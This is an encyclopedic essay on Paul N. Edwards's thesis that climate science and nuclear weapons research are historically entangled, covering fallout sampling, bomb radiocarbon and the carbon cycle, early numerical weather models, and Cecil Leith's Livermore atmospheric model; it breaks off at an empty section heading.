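# Paul N. Edwards on the shared history of climate science and nuclear weapons research

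## Edwards's argument and where he made it

Paul N. Edwards is a historian of computing and climate science who has taught mainly at the University of Michigan and Stanford University. In *Entangled histories* (2012), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued that climate science and nuclear weapons research grew up together. Radioactive carbon let scientists follow carbon through air, sea and living things. The first climate modellers solved their equations in much the same way as bomb designers did. Climate models, in turn, gave scientists and politicians a fuller idea of what a nuclear war would do to life on Earth.

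Edwards came to this subject through military history. He finished a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1988 with a dissertation on computers in the American Cold War, which he developed into his first book, *The Closed World* (1996). The bookseller Powell's describes it as a history of the links among Cold War military projects, digital computers and the origins of cybernetics, cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence. In a chapter excerpted on the podcast The Cache Flush (2023), Edwards calls the US armed forces "the single most important driver of digital computer development" from the early 1940s to the early 1960s, although universities and companies did most of the research. If he is right, a meteorologist who ran a weather model in 1955 was probably using a technology whose development military money had sped up, even if she had no contact with weapons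 designers.

The nuclear winter dispute of the 1980s led Edwards from computers to climate. Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that smoke from fires could cause after a nuclear war, and researchers had arrived at the idea by applying climate models to war. Climate models were therefore closely related to his work as a historian of military computing, as Edwards recalled in 2011 in Rorotoko's feature on *A Vast Machine*. He began to study them seriously at Stanford in 1994, and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider tutored him for years. He moved to Michigan in 1999, published *A Vast Machine*, his history of climate knowledge, in 2010, and returned to Stanford in 2017, according to *Paul N. Edwards*, a biography from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). At Stanford he has directed the programme in Science, Technology and Society and helped to run an initiative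 on existential risks.

He has also worked inside the institutions he writes about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews the state of climate science every five to seven years. Edwards was one of 234 lead authors of the physical-science volume of its Sixth Assessment Report from 2018 to 2021, according to his Stanford profile, *Paul Edwards*. He was the first social scientist in that role, according to CISAC's announcement, *Paul N. Edwards appointed as a lead author for the Sixth Assessment Report*. He helped write the volume's opening chapter, *Framing, Context and Methods*, by Chen, Rojas and colleagues (2021).

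### Why there are no climate data without models

The 2012 essay draws on ideas that Edwards had worked out in *A Vast Machine* (2010). The best known is a slogan from the book's first page, "without models, there are no data." He means it literally. A figure such as the average temperature of the Earth in 1900, for example, has to be calculated with models.

Climate is the average of weather over years, decades and longer. Observers took scattered instrument readings at the surface from the seventeenth century and systematic ones from the 1850s, but good records of the air above the ground begin only in the 1950s. Readings are dense in some regions and very sparse in others. Thermometers changed, observers changed their habits, and weather stations moved. Moving a station from a hilltop to a valley produces a jump in temperature unrelated to the climate, so scientists have to estimate the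 jump and remove it. They also have to estimate temperatures in places where nobody had a thermometer. Each estimate is a calculation based on assumptions, and Edwards counts every one as a model. He calls gathering the readings "making global data" and correcting and blending them "making data global". Different centres do this work differently, which is why, as he later wrote in *Control Earth*, an essay in Places Journal, their temperature records show small but noticeable differences.

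Edwards uses the term "data analysis models" for techniques that correct and fill in old readings. Reanalysis models simulate the weather but force the simulation to stay close to actual observations, which produces a uniform record for the whole planet at every altitude. Simulation models start from physical theory. The important kind for the history of weapons research is the general circulation model, which calculates the large-scale motion of the atmosphere from physical equations. The programmer divides the air into grid cells. The computer works out how much mass, energy and momentum pass from each cell to its neighbours in a short interval, ten minutes or so in recent models, then repeats the calculation until it has covered decades or centuries of simulated time.

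Edwards wrote the book partly against people who set models against data. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who complained in 2009 that climate researchers "forget they are only models". Edwards's answer works well against anyone who proposes to wait for a global temperature record free of modelling, since no such record can exist, but it is weaker as a general defence of models. He uses "modelling" for both correcting for a station that moved and simulating the next century of climate. The reasons to doubt them are quite different, so a reader can accept the correction while staying wary of the simulation. Edwards partly concedes this, saying that a lot is still wrong with climate models and that scientists may never solve some of the problems.

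Climate knowledge depends on patient work by too many people to belong to any one laboratory. Edwards calls the system that produces it a knowledge infrastructure. He defines such infrastructures, in a passage quoted in *Knowledge Infrastructures* (2021), as "robust networks of people, artifacts, and institutions" for producing particular kinds of knowledge about nature and society, passing it on and keeping it in good order. For climate, the infrastructure includes weather stations, balloons, satellites, the laboratories that run general circulation models, and the IPCC. It grew piece by piece. National weather services linked their reports in the nineteenth century, and in the 1960s these links became the World Weather Watch, a global system for observing and forecasting. Edwards attributes that last step to forecasters' need for data, the appeal of satellites and Cold War politics.

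On this view, a historian asking what weapons research gave to climate science would look for more than a single discovery. A sampling station, a piece of code, a budget or a physicist who changed jobs would all count. The drawback is that networks this large have links to almost everything, so a historian who looks for connections between two of them will certainly find some. The interesting question is how much each connection mattered.

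### The claims of the 2012 essay

*Entangled histories* takes up thirteen pages of the Bulletin's special issue on climate change, according to Edwards's *Curriculum Vitae*. Its abstract condenses the argument into nine sentences, and what follows is the argument as the abstract gives it. Edwards makes these claims there:

- Fallout is radioactive material from a nuclear explosion that travels through the air and settles to the ground. The networks that tracked the radiation plume from the Fukushima accident, and forecast where it would go, are "direct descendants" of systems and computer models for tracing fallout from weapons tests.
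- Radiocarbon is carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays make naturally and that nuclear explosions also make. By tracing it through the atmosphere, the oceans and living things, scientists learned how carbon circulates, and this was crucial to understanding human-caused climate change.
- The earliest global climate models relied on numerical methods "very similar" to the ones that weapons designers had developed. The designers needed to solve the equations of fluid motion in order to analyse the shock waves from nuclear explosions.
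- Had weapons designers and testers not done their work, scientists "would know much less than they now do" about the atmosphere. The debt is especially large for carbon dioxide, which warms the Earth, and for aerosols, which cool it.
- Only through climate models did scientists and political leaders grasp how much nuclear weapons could destroy, other species as well as human beings.
- Since the end of the Cold War, US national laboratories that the government built for weapons work have turned their supercomputers, their modelling expertise and their skill with very large data sets to climate change.

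Aerosols are fine particles suspended in the air, such as soot, dust and sulphates; Chen and colleagues also include liquid droplets. Aerosols cool the Earth overall, but this is easy to miss because the warming from greenhouse gases is greater. In *Control Earth*, Edwards describes simulations that include the greenhouse gases people have emitted but leave out the aerosols, and these simulated Earths warm more than the real one has.

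Most of the claims in this list concern what climate science received from weapons work, but one concerns what scientists and political leaders learned from climate models about the destructive power of nuclear weapons.

Edwards restated the case at Stanford on 9 May 2016, in a talk called *Knowledge Infrastructures for a Changing Planet*. By then he was describing two surprisingly similar knowledge infrastructures, one for weapons and one for climate, with "frequent exchanges" between secret and civilian work. He said that since the 1940s both fields had depended heavily on computer models, used related physics and numerical methods, and shared people and equipment. He added that fallout monitoring had produced critical knowledge about the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, and that scientists had laid the groundwork for the idea of nuclear winter long before the 1980s. He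 also gave more weight to the period after the Cold War, when the exchange became "even more significant". For example, a programme at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory is now in charge of the main international comparison of climate models.

The 2016 summary is more cautious. It does not say that scientists would know much less without the bomb, and it says only that radiocarbon from weapons tests "contributed to" understanding of the carbon cycle. It also describes two infrastructures that trade with each other, rather than one that descends from the other. Edwards may have stressed different things for a different audience, but the change of wording shows that "entangled" can describe different relationships.

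### Three things "entangled" can mean

Some of Edwards's claims are about shared tools and people, some are about direct descent, and some are about what would have happened if history had gone differently. A historian could prove that the tools and people were shared without settling what would have happened otherwise.

Shared tools and people are the easiest to show, using ordinary historical evidence such as employment records, logs of computer time, the equations and methods in published papers, and the names on both sides of a collaboration. This evidence can prove only so much, because two fields may use the same method either because one learned it from the other or because both took it from somewhere else. Air in a storm and gas behind a shock wave both obey the equations of fluid motion, and solving those equations on a digital computer presents much the same difficulties in either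 case. The abstract's phrase "very similar" is suitably careful, since similar methods need not be borrowed. *The Closed World* gives another reason for caution. If the armed forces drove the development of computers in general, then weapons designers and weather forecasters may resemble each other because of that common source.

A claim of direct descent needs more evidence, with names and dates: the particular network or program, the people who adapted it, and the stations, code, staff or funds that survived the change. It is not enough that a later system did a similar job. In his abstract, Edwards uses the language of descent for the radiation networks. His claim about the national laboratories has the same form, because the institutions themselves continued and changed their work. *A Vast Machine* is of limited help in tracing descent in this detail. Edwards interviewed five of the first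 generation of climate modellers at length, but he used most of his interviews as background, decided against pursuing archives in great depth, and says that he did not try to assign credit systematically. These are reasonable choices in a book about large systems, but they mean that a claim about who took what from whom usually needs support from elsewhere.

The counterfactual claim that scientists "would know much less" without weapons work is the boldest in the essay and the hardest to test. Edwards himself explains what a test would require in *Control Earth*, which begins from the point that any experiment needs a control, a case in which the supposed cause is absent. Climate scientists have no second Earth to use as a control, so they simulate one. They run their models for the years from 1850 to 2005 with all the observed influences on climate, human and natural, and then run them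 again with only natural influences, such as volcanic eruptions. Both sets of runs are compatible with the measured temperatures until around 1960, but after 1980 none of the natural-only runs comes close to the observed warming. Because the climate also varies by chance, the scientists use many runs and compare the observed record with the full range of results. In *Space, Time, Mass* (2025) Edwards calls models the "next-best alternative" to an actual control.

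Nobody can rerun the history of science in this way, so historians have to use substitutes. One is to look for another route to the same knowledge, such as a natural tracer that could have replaced a radioactive one, or a civilian weather service that was already planning the same measurements. Another is to look at what scientists discovered, and when, in countries that never tested a bomb, such as Sweden and Japan. Less has been written about this than there should be. In *A Vast Machine*, Edwards regrets that Swedish, British, German, Japanese and Soviet work receives less attention than it deserves, and warns that readers could overestimate the American role.

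The claim is about what scientists know "now", which in 2012 meant some six decades after the first large programmes of weapons tests. Evidence that the tests brought a discovery forward by ten years would be important for understanding the 1950s, but it would not show that scientists in 2012 would have known much less without the tests, because civilian research might have caught up long before.

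Much also depends on what one imagines away. Without the test explosions, but with the laboratories and their computers, climate science would lose a tracer. Without the laboratories, it would also lose some methods and people. Without the whole Cold War, the losses might include much of the early digital computer and part of the impetus for the World Weather Watch. Even the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, an eighteen-month programme in which tens of thousands of researchers pooled their resources to measure the planet, had links to the military. The article *A benchmark for the environment* treats it as pivotal in the transfer of ideas about the global environment from Western security establishments to conservationists. "Much less" becomes easier to believe with each thing removed, but by the end the claim is about military spending in general and only partly about nuclear weapons.

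## Tracing fallout and radioactive carbon

In *Political Fallout*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi counts 435 nuclear tests in the open by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1945 and 1963, with a combined force equal to about 400 million tons of TNT. Each test threw radioactive material into the air at a time and place that the testers knew. Although the tests were not meant to study the wind, anyone who collected the debris could work out where the air had gone and how long it had taken.

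The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, began collecting debris because it worried about people's health. Its Project Gabriel estimated the radiation hazard from fallout in a nuclear war. In 1949 Nicholas Smith of Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded for the project that the worst long-range danger was strontium-90. It behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes through plants and milk into bone. Nobody knew how it had spread. In the summer of 1953 a conference at the RAND Corporation, a research contractor, recommended a worldwide survey, which became Project Sunshine.

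The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Report on Project GABRIEL* (1954) describes the simple methods used. At about 100 stations in the United States and 50 abroad, staff set out a square foot of sticky paper or plastic on a stand two feet high, then folded it and posted it to a laboratory in New York, which measured its radioactivity. For Project Sunshine, three laboratories analysed soil, alfalfa, dairy products, rain and human bones, with samples from about 20 foreign countries. Researchers also tried to relate the strontium-90 in babies from a large city to the amount in the local milk.

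The early figures were rough. The commission's staff assumed in their calculations that the sticky paper caught everything that fell on it, though they believed that it probably caught less than half. Soil near Chicago contained about five times as much strontium-90 as they had estimated from the paper. The weapons programme paid for this science, but its secrecy also hindered the work, because the commission would not admit that the survey existed and so had trouble getting suitable samples from other countries.

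### How long debris stays in the air

How much debris fell on North America depended largely on how high the bomb lifted it. When testers in Nevada exploded a bomb of 5 kilotons or less in the air (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT), a large part of the debris stayed below about 20,000 feet, where rain could wash it out, and about 15 percent came down on the continent. Bombs of 10 kilotons or more carried about 99 percent of their debris above the rain, and about 1 percent fell on the continent. RAND's researchers calculated that a millimetre of rain would remove half the radioactivity from the air it fell through. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission estimated that half the debris from the Nevada tests of spring 1953 took between a week and two months to fall out.

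Debris stays up longer in the stratosphere because no rain falls there and the air mixes very slowly up and down. To find out how much longer, scientists needed to compare the amount of debris there with the rate at which it fell. They first estimated the amount by subtracting the strontium-90 that had landed from the total the tests had produced. For the winter of 1957–58, this gave estimates from 1 to 3 million curies (a unit of radioactivity). From late 1956, balloons also carried filters to between 50,000 and 90,000 feet, and these samples suggested a figure nearer 1 million. If the amount is smaller and the fallout rate is the same, debris must be leaving sooner. In 1960 H. W. Feely argued in *Science* that the low concentrations implied a short stay. Such knowledge mattered again when scientists asked how long smoke from burning cities would block the sun.

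Scientists also disagreed about why strontium-90 fell most heavily in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. Willard Libby, the inventor of radiocarbon dating and by then a member of the commission, thought debris spread evenly through the stratosphere and that uneven rain and smaller tests explained the pattern. Lester Machta of the US Weather Bureau thought the stratosphere mixed slowly and drifted towards the poles, so that debris came down mainly in the middle latitudes in late winter and spring. E. A. Martell thought debris from tests at high latitudes came down sooner than debris from the tropics.

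These theories about air had different implications for which tests were to blame for the fallout. If Libby was right, much of the strontium-90 in American soil came from Nevada and from small Soviet tests. Machta's theory pointed to tests in the equatorial Pacific, and Martell's to large Soviet ones. To help decide, the commission's scientists looked for tungsten-185, which the Pacific tests of 1958 had produced in unusually large amounts. They called this a tracer experiment, so by then the experiment was partly planned. Later radiocarbon measurements favour Machta's account of where and when debris descends. It entered the lower air mostly at middle and high latitudes, in each hemisphere's spring.

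Higuchi studies fallout as a political problem of this sort, asking why governments had come to see it as unacceptable by 1963, although the average dose from worldwide fallout was only a fraction of natural background radiation. He considers that year's Partial Test Ban Treaty, which drove the superpowers' tests underground, one of the first Cold War treaties on a global environmental problem, and finds that it did far more to limit pollution than to limit the arms race. He adds that soldiers and residents near the test sites received much higher doses, and that governments acknowledged some of their illnesses only in the 1980s and early 1990s. In his abstract, Edwards treats fallout mainly as a source of knowledge. Higuchi's history is a useful corrective because governments began sampling fallout to measure a danger they were creating themselves.

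### Radiocarbon before and after the bomb

Scientists can trace carbon with radiocarbon, or carbon-14, as they trace dust with strontium-90. Cosmic rays release neutrons high in the atmosphere, and these turn nitrogen into carbon-14. The carbon-14 combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, which plants absorb and the sea dissolves. Carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years, meaning that half of any quantity decays in that time. Coal and oil are millions of years old, so practically all their carbon-14 has decayed, and burning them dilutes the radiocarbon in the air. Hans Suess (1955) reported this dilution in *Radiocarbon concentration in modern wood*, and scientists now call it the Suess effect.

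Burning fossil fuel lowered radiocarbon's share of atmospheric carbon only slightly. Between 1860 and 1954, people burned enough of it to release carbon dioxide equal to about 13 percent of the amount in the atmosphere. If all of that had stayed in the air, and the air had exchanged no carbon with the sea or plants, radiocarbon's share would have fallen by more than 11 percent. *Reduction of atmospheric radiocarbon concentration by fossil fuel carbon dioxide* reports a fall of 2.03 percent, based on wood samples from both hemispheres. The air had evidently been exchanging carbon with much larger stores. In *Carbon Dioxide Exchange Between Atmosphere and Ocean* (1957), Revelle and Suess used natural radiocarbon in wood and marine material to estimate that a molecule of carbon dioxide spends about ten years in the air before it dissolves in the sea.

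Neutrons from nuclear explosions make radiocarbon in the same way. By 1963–64 the tests had nearly doubled radiocarbon's share in the lower air of the northern hemisphere, an effect some fifty times larger than the Suess effect. The peak reached a station in Austria in August 1963 and one in Senegal in July 1964, so air from the northern middle latitudes takes about a year to reach the tropics. After the peak, the share fell roughly exponentially.

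Radioactive decay caused almost none of the fall. The fraction of radiocarbon that survives after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/5730), so about 0.18 percent decays in 15 years. If the natural share is 100 and bombs raise it to 200, decay alone would leave it at 199.6 fifteen years later. The actual fall was far larger, and nearly all of it came from mixing and from exchange with the oceans and plants, with further dilution by carbon from fossil fuels also contributing.

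Graven, Warren and colleagues (2024), in *Bomb radiocarbon evidence for strong global carbon uptake and turnover*, traced where radiocarbon went between 1963 and 1967, when no large tests were adding more. In units of 10^26 atoms, the stratosphere lost about 200, while the lower atmosphere gained about 40 and the ocean about 80. They could not measure the land's gain directly, because new leaves and old soil contain such different amounts of radiocarbon, so they calculated it from the rest of the budget as 86 ± 18. In the only land model that simulates radiocarbon as part of a full Earth system model, the land gained only about 40. They concluded that plants must now turn at least 80 billion tonnes of carbon a year into new growth, compared with 43 to 76 billion in current models, and must also release it sooner. Their stratospheric figures came from reports by the Health and Safety Laboratory,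 the commission laboratory that had earlier counted the sticky papers. The study is good evidence for Edwards, because it shows scientists still learning about the carbon cycle from bomb tests sixty years later.

These results show that an average molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air for about ten years, but not that extra carbon dioxide disappears that quickly. Suppose the air contains 100 units of carbon, and every year the sea absorbs 10 and releases 10. An average molecule then stays in the air for ten years, but the total remains at 100. Bomb radiocarbon measures this exchange. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air falls only if the sea and land absorb more than they release, and the difference is small compared with the flows in each direction. On balance, vegetation and soils absorb about 30 percent of human emissions, according to Graven and colleagues. The sea's surface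 can absorb only a limited amount until it mixes with deeper water, which happens slowly, so part of the added carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries or longer. The abstract by Revelle and Suess infers from the ten-year lifetime that the oceans must have absorbed most of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which does not follow from the lifetime alone.

### From fallout sampling to the test-ban network

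In 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, is building a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories to detect violations, according to its *International Monitoring System Map*. Eighty stations detect radioactive particles or gases, and the rest detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air. The organisation had certified 73 of the 80 by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had also certified 26 of 40 systems for detecting noble gases such as xenon, which can leak from an underground test even when the radioactive particles stay buried.

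The whole network was about 90 percent complete in November 2026. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that a listening station in Antarctica was certified that October. *30 years later* (2026), from the physicians' campaign group IPPNW, notes that the treaty was still not in force on its thirtieth anniversary. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine had not done so in late 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

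In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, and the treaty organisation's stations detected the radioactive plume as it crossed the Pacific and spread around the northern hemisphere. Edwards calls the networks that tracked the plume direct descendants of the fallout programmes. The treaty network's methods do descend from those programmes. Analysts in the 1950s already drew air through filters and looked for short-lived substances such as barium-140, which loses half its radioactivity in 13 days, to tell fresh debris from old. But the treaty's negotiators chose the station sites in 1996, and a new organisation runs them for a different purpose. Sunshine measured the effects of known explosions, while the treaty organisation looks for ones that a government might hide. Edwards's phrase fits the American domestic network better. The US Public Health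 Service ran 44 stations in the 1950s to warn of fresh fallout. The Environmental Protection Agency later took over the service's monitoring, and the agency's stations measured particles from Fukushima.

### What scientists would have known without the tests

The idea that fossil fuels were warming the Earth predates nuclear weapons. Guy Callendar, a British engineer, argued in 1938 that nearly all the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels had stayed in the air. His critics replied that the old measurements were too poor to show any increase, and many scientists assumed that the oceans would absorb the excess. Charles David Keeling answered the first objection by measuring carbon dioxide in the air year after year, which produced the rising curve that AIP's *Initial Conditions Episode 2* (2022) discusses. His method did not depend on fallout or any radioactive tracer.

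Scientists also did not need the bomb to identify fossil fuel as the source, because Suess found the dilution using natural radiocarbon. *Changes to Carbon Isotopes in Atmospheric CO2 Over the Industrial Era* (Graven, Keeling and Rogelj, 2020) explains that burning fossil fuel and clearing land also reduce the share of carbon-13, a stable heavy form of carbon, in the air. Nuclear tests did not affect the carbon-13 evidence, but they swamped the Suess effect just as scientists were learning to use it.

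This was a loss. *Natural atmospheric 14C variation and the Suess effect* (Tans, de Jong and Mook, 1979) describes the dilution of radiocarbon by fossil fuel as an important test for models that predict carbon dioxide, because fossil fuel also causes the rise in carbon dioxide and the two changes happen at similar speeds. A sudden pulse from bombs is better at revealing fast exchange, but predicting the effect of a century of emissions depends more on the slow response. Fossil dilution will again be the main influence on radiocarbon in the coming decades. EARTH Magazine's *Fossil fuels diluting atmospheric radiocarbon* reports that if emissions keep growing, by 2050 radiocarbon dating will be unable to distinguish a new T-shirt from a robe worn by William the Conqueror.

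Edwards's "much less" looks too strong for the basic facts about carbon dioxide. Without the tests, scientists would very probably still have known that it was rising and why, and roughly how fast the air exchanges it with the sea. The claim is more convincing for the turnover of carbon in plants, where the sudden pulse of radioactive carbon was hard to replace, and for the movement of air in the stratosphere. But researchers had other tracers for the stratosphere, and the Atomic Energy Commission itself paid for studies that followed ozone and water vapour.

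The armed forces also paid for much of this research, including work that did not depend on nuclear tests. Ronald Doel's 2003 article examines the military's wider influence on the environmental sciences in the United States. Lepore (2017), in *A Note about Sources*, lists it among the readings for her *New Yorker* essay on nuclear weapons and the climate debate. In their 1957 paper, for example, Revelle and Suess based their ten-year estimate on natural radiocarbon rather than bomb debris, but a contract with the US Office of Naval Research funded part of the research behind it.

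## Weapons laboratories and early models of the atmosphere

Shock waves and winter storms obey the same equations of fluid motion, which are hard to solve. A moving fluid carries its momentum along with it, so the equation for its velocity *u* contains the term *u*(∂*u*/∂*x*), the velocity multiplied by its own rate of change across space. This term makes the equation nonlinear, so nobody can work out a complicated flow by adding simple ones together. Mathematicians can write the solution as a formula only in special cases.

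The finite-difference method gives an approximate answer by working through grid cells and short time steps, as a general circulation model does. If *f* is the air pressure and neighbouring grid points are Δ*x* apart, the slope of the pressure at *x* is roughly [*f*(*x* + Δ*x*) − *f*(*x* − Δ*x*)] / 2Δ*x*. The modeller uses the slopes to calculate the forces, and the forces to calculate how the wind changes over a short interval. The next step starts from the new winds and pressures.

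Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, published a method for calculating the weather with grids and finite differences in 1922, more than twenty years before the first atomic bomb, so meteorology did not get these techniques from weapons designers. He had tried the method by hand while serving with an ambulance unit on the Western Front. After six weeks of arithmetic, he calculated that the pressure over central Europe would rise by 145 millibars in six hours, about a seventh of the normal pressure at sea level. *Richardson's Forecast* (Lynch, 2004) explains the error. The observed winds and pressures were slightly out of balance, which produced large, rapid waves in the calculation, and Richardson then assumed that the pressure would keep changing at its initial rate for six hours. He was a Quaker, and in 1920 he resigned from Britain's Meteorological Office on grounds of conscience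 because it had become linked to the Air Ministry.

### Von Neumann and the first computer forecast

Weapons work helped to provide a computer fast enough for Richardson's method and a powerful advocate for the method. John von Neumann, a mathematician in Princeton, was simulating nuclear explosions on early computers and saw that forecasting was a similar problem. In 1946 he began to argue for applying computers to the weather. His project's funding proposal promised better forecasts, better-planned observations and a first step towards influencing the weather. Von Neumann was strongly anti-communist and, as Edwards recounts in *A Brief History of Atmospheric General Circulation Modeling* (2000), hoped that the United States might use weather control as a weapon, for example by causing a drought that ruined Soviet harvests.

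The Weather Bureau, the Navy and the Air Force paid for a group of meteorologists at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, and the Atomic Energy Commission later contributed, according to the American Institute of Physics. In 1950 the group, led by Jule Charney, ran the first computer forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The grid covered North America with 270 points about 700 km apart, and each time step was three hours. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce, partly because the team had to print and sort punched cards between runs.

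The three-hour step was possible only because Charney had simplified the equations. In each step, the computer calculates the new value at a grid point from the values at neighbouring points. If a wave can cross more than one cell during a step, the new value depends on points that the calculation ignores, and the errors can grow until they make the forecast useless. In one dimension, the step Δ*t* must therefore satisfy Δ*t* ≤ Δ*x*/*c*, where Δ*x* is the width of a cell and *c* is the speed of the fastest wave or wind in the equations.

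The full equations of the atmosphere include sound and other waves that travel at about 300 metres a second. Such a wave crosses a 700 km grid cell in about 39 minutes. A time step can be no longer than that, so a 24-hour forecast would need at least 38 steps. Charney's equations left these waves out, so the wind was the fastest motion left. At 40 metres a second, air takes about 4.9 hours to cross the cell. The limit falls to about 3.4 hours if the wind blows diagonally across the grid, but a three-hour step still satisfies it, and eight steps cover 24 hours.

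Forecasters and bomb designers faced related equations, but the designers could not use the simplification that made the 1950 forecast practical. It removed fast pressure waves, which include the shocks that the designers wanted to study. Both fields used the same rule about time steps, but it came from mathematicians in Göttingen in the 1920s. Lynch notes that von Neumann was there when Hans Lewy discovered it.

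### Artificial viscosity

Artificial viscosity, a kind of friction that a programmer adds to a simulation, is a better candidate for a method that weapons designers passed on to climate modellers. Across a shock, the pressure jumps over a distance far smaller than any practical grid cell, and finite differences produce false ripples behind the jump. According to *CFD Before CFD* (Rider and Mattsson, 2013), Hans Bethe and his colleagues at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, encountered these ripples in 1944. They got usable results by tracking the shock separately, but this became too difficult in more complex problems.

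Robert Richtmyer, also at Los Alamos, found another solution in 1948. He added a term that acts like extra pressure, proportional to (Δ*x*)²(∂*u*/∂*x*)². The term is tiny where the flow is smooth and large where the velocity changes sharply, so it spreads the shock over a few cells and damps the ripples. *Artificial Viscosity* (2022) explains that this spreading does little harm because viscosity affects only the detailed shape of a shock, not its speed or the size of the jump across it. Richtmyer and von Neumann published the method in 1950, but Richtmyer's original report remained secret until 1993.

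Weather models have a similar problem with small eddies. In the atmosphere, large eddies pass energy down to smaller ones, and friction eventually turns it into heat. A model cannot represent eddies smaller than its grid cells, so energy can build up at the smallest scale it does represent. Joseph Smagorinsky, who led the US Weather Bureau's climate modelling, dealt with this in 1963 by adding a viscosity proportional to (Δ*x*)² times the size of the velocity gradient. This friction has the same mathematical form as Richtmyer's, and *Energy Dissipation in the Smagorinsky Model of Turbulence* (2016) treats the two as equivalent.

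Rider and Mattsson say that Smagorinsky took the idea from the weapons work. In their account, Charney suggested "von Neumann's viscosity" after an early simulation by his colleague Norman Phillips became unstable, and Smagorinsky used it in the next model. This is plausible, because Smagorinsky worked with von Neumann, Charney and Phillips in 1955–56. But Rider and Mattsson give no source for the suggestion, and they mistakenly describe Phillips's simulation of an idealised atmosphere as one of the eastern United States. According to the documentation of MITgcm, a model of the ocean and atmosphere, Smagorinsky instead chose his formula by considering Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence. Both accounts could be true if he borrowed a formula and then found a better physical reason for it. The formula probably came from the bomb codes, but the evidence does not prove it.

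### Leith's model at Livermore

Cecil "Chuck" Leith went directly from weapons research to modelling the weather. He joined the Manhattan Project in 1943, after a degree in mathematics, and worked on separating uranium. When the Livermore weapons laboratory opened in California in 1952, he moved there and wrote programs to simulate thermonuclear explosions. Around 1958 he finished another large explosion code and began to doubt that such work had a future, because governments seemed to be moving towards a nuclear test ban. In *An Interview with Chuck Leith*, Leith (1994) recalls that this was part of the reason he looked for other complicated things to simulate. He had known about von Neumann's forecasting project since about 1950.

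Leith first ran a trial. He collected the reports that US weather stations sent by Teletype, wrote a program to estimate conditions between the stations, and simulated a box of air over the country to see whether it behaved at all like the real atmosphere. It did, so he planned a larger model. Edward Teller, the physicist who then directed Livermore, strongly encouraged him. The laboratory was also about to receive the LARC, a computer that its staff expected to be ten times faster than any they had. Leith knew little meteorology, so he spent the summer of 1960 writing his code at a meteorological institute in Stockholm, where he could use the library and consult experts. He worked from the LARC's manual and wrote in a language close to machine code. When the computer arrived that October, he could start before colleagues who were waiting for software to translate their programs.

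Leith's first version had five levels of air and a grid spacing of 5° in latitude and longitude. It ran from the equator to 60°N, with an imaginary frictionless wall at each edge. The northern wall avoided the problem of very narrow grid cells near the pole, where lines of longitude converge. In this model, water evaporated, moved with the air and fell as rain, and the sun rose and set. It had land and sea but no mountains. By 1963 Leith could report a stable run of seven months in a permanent January, and a later version had six levels and reached the pole. In *At the dawn of global climate modeling*, Hamilton (2020) considers it reasonable to call Leith's model the first comprehensive model of the atmosphere's circulation.

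Leith published almost nothing on his results, so few meteorologists could have read about his work. He made films instead. A camera photographed maps of pressure, temperature and rain from a screen, and a Hollywood company, Pacific Title, helped him combine the black-and-white frames into colour. Early in 1962 he showed a film at a conference in Los Angeles, where the audience included most of the leading modellers. Some colleagues accused him of showmanship, and some of these critics later made films of their own.

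Viewers noticed that pressure in the tropics of Leith's model rose and fell every 12 hours. Real pressure near the equator does the same, varying by about 1.2 hectopascals (millibars) either side of the average. The cause was still a puzzle, because the sun heats the air mainly in a 24-hour cycle. When J. W. Hardy of Livermore analysed 16 days of a simulation in 1968, he found a 12-hour tide of about 0.9 hectopascals that peaked at almost the right time of day. This was an impressive success, because Leith had not programmed any tide, but the model was right partly for the wrong reason. It left out the absorption of sunlight by ozone high in the stratosphere, which drives much of the real tide. Hamilton thinks it plausible that the model's artificial upper boundary strengthened the tide enough to largely make up for the missing ozone.

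Edwards and Hamilton disagree about when Leith began work on his atmospheric model. Edwards wrote in 2000 that Leith started in 1960 and had a working model by 1961. Hamilton puts the start around 1958 and infers that the model was running by late 1960. Leith's recollections fit either account. He was thinking about the atmosphere by the late 1950s, prepared for "about a year or so" before the LARC arrived, and at one point dated his first results to 1961. The difference hardly affects his claim to have been first, since Smagorinsky was still presenting models without moisture at the end of 1960.

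The historians also differ on why Teller supported the work. Edwards attributes it to Teller's long interest in modifying the weather, which would link Leith's model to von Neumann's hopes for weather control. Hamilton notes that Leith never explained Teller's interest, and that Teller had given a talk in 1957 on warming from carbon dioxide. Teller later encouraged Leith's student Michael MacCracken to study ice ages with a simplified version of the model. His interest in Arctic ice came from other people's proposals to melt it with nuclear explosions, which he opposed. He was evidently curious about both deliberate and accidental changes to the climate, and the surviving evidence does not show which mattered more to him in 1960.

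Leith stopped developing the model in about 1965. He had given the model's air an unrealistically high viscosity to suppress small waves, which caused serious problems and led him to the theory of turbulence. In 1968 he left for the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, where he later directed the climate division but did not resume work on the model.

### What later climate models inherited

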